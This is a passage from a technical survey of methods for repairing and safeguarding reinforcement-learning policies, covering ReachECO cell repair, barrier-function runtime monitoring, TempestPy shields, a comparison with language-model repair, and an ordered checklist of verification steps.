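In the steering task, 1,000 sampled runs produced no violations, which meant the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The analysis then found a possible violation at the third step. Several of the cells changed by the repair are in regions the sampled runs almost never reached, so Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the repair removed a rare danger or only made the policy pass a cautious analysis.

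All three tasks have relatively few state variables, and the computation needed grows quickly as searches get longer. The method also needs a controller made of cells, so it can't patch an ordinary, already trained neural network.

### Repair by runtime monitoring

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, repair neural networks without knowing the equations of the environment. They need only the set of unsafe states and a simulator. Alongside the policy, they train a second network called a *barrier function*, $B$. It should be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is 0 or more, it should also satisfy

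$$\dot B(x) + B(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is its rate of change. As $B$ approaches zero, it can fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. If all three conditions held everywhere, they would prove the policy safe.

A monitor checks the conditions at states the policy visits and flags states where the conditions fail, often before a violation happens. Training then resumes on the flagged states. Zhou and colleagues also turn warnings into training data, but their safety controller has to use a model of the system to predict several steps ahead.

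Yu and colleagues tested a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The share of time it spent in safe states rose from 93.99% to 99.13% after retraining on 548 flagged states, which included warnings raised before a violation. Retraining only on states where a violation had already happened gave 96.61%, even though it used 878 flagged states, so the earlier warnings were more useful for training.

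This figure is a share of time, not runs. Each run lasted about two minutes, so the repaired drone was still unsafe for an average of one second per run. Yu and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee and works best on policies that are already at least 90% safe.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield can stop some of the violations that remain after a repair. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the other replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. The second version works with any finished policy.

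A shield has to plan ahead. For example, it must brake a car heading for a cliff long before the car reaches the edge. The shield therefore needs a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) used models at least ten billion times smaller than the full system, and they point out that the results are only as good as the model.

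Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that builds shields with an extension of Storm. It calculates the risk of each action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{\min}(s'),$$

where $v_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from the next state. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. If every action is above it, the shield allows only the least risky.

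For the robot with a nearly empty battery, moving to a room without a charger has a risk of 1, cleaning has a risk of 0.5 and charging has a risk of 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, no action qualifies, so the shield makes the robot charge.

The limit applies to each action, not to the whole run. If a policy repeatedly takes an action with a 1% risk of a violation, and returns to a completely safe state whenever no violation occurs, a shield with a 1% limit will never intervene. After 100 such actions, the probability of at least one violation is 63%.

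Pranger and Könighofer tested the tool on agents learning to cross small grids. On a slippery path beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling into the lava. In a second test, only the shielded agents learned to avoid a patrolling opponent.

The grids come from MiniGridSafe, a companion library that generates the model automatically, which removes much of the expert work. For most other environments, the user still has to write a model in PRISM. TempestPy lists every state, so it can handle only small models. The agents had shields from the start of training, so the experiments don't show how well an unsafe policy would perform its task if a shield were added after training.

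When the environment is unknown, *RECREG* (2026) learns a model of it from data, and its safety guarantees are then statistical. It guarantees safety from the start of training only when it has the true model.

### Formal methods compared with language-model repair

| Method | Guarantee | Scale | What it needs | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Proof for a given starting region | Few state variables | Unsafe states, bounds on the dynamics and a controller made of cells | A list of changed cells, without reasons |
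| Fault fixing | Listed faults removed, and sometimes a proof for the whole policy | Too many states to list | A formal failure condition and, for proofs, a model | Changed scores in decision trees |
| Runtime monitoring | None | Neural networks and complex simulators | Unsafe states and a simulator | A retrained network |
| Shield | A risk limit for each action | Small models | A formal requirement and a model | A large table, which trees can summarise |
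| Language-model repair | None without a separate check | Robot policies with billions of parameters, tested mainly on task success | A description in words can be enough | Reasons in plain language, which may be false |

A language model's main advantage is that it can start without a formal requirement, but it can't yet be relied on to write one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a translation is wrong, the verifier may prove that a policy meets the wrong safety requirement.

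A language model's advantage in readability is also uncertain. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains shields with decision trees. For one highway problem, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A tree with 57 nodes sorted its states by level of danger, and smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, showed which actions were safe. These trees match the shield exactly, whereas a language model's explanation may not match the policy. However, Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees, not whether people understand them.

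It is still unclear whether a language model adds anything when a formal method can be used. The studies used different policies and requirements, so they don't show which approach would better repair a given policy. If a formal search already finds a safe action, a language model's suggestion may be redundant.

A language model could speed up the search for repairs by suggesting which actions to try first. In the car-following task, ReachECO took 29 seconds when it tried 11 actions and 5 seconds when it tried only full braking. A bad suggestion would waste time but wouldn't make the result unsafe, because ReachECO verifies every repair. Kresse and colleagues didn't test this idea, but they did use generative AI to help derive the formulas for the regions between decisions, and then checked its work themselves.

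### An order of checks

A repair guided by a language model could go through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down the safety requirement and have a person apply it to several safe and unsafe runs. This catches a requirement that is missing or means the wrong thing.
2. Compare the repair with a plain retry and with a repair based on a shuffled diagnosis. This catches improvements that have nothing to do with the diagnosis.
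3. Restore the simulator, take each proposed action and let the current policy continue, several times. This catches sensible actions that the policy can't follow up, and actions that worked once by luck.
4. Choose one candidate and run it against the old policy from fresh, identical starts. This catches a candidate that won by chance and a repair that replaces old violations with new ones.
5. Test tasks and states that the repair wasn't meant to affect, and report task success beside violations. This catches side effects and policies that are safe because they do almost nothing.
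6. Repeat the original search for failures on the repaired policy. This catches failures that the first one had hidden.
7. Verify the policy formally if a suitable model exists. Otherwise, complete enough clean runs for the required bound, such as 3,000 for a violation rate below 0.1%. This catches violations too rare for the earlier tests.
8. Keep a shield or monitor running after deployment, and record every intervention. This catches dangers that the simulator or model left out.
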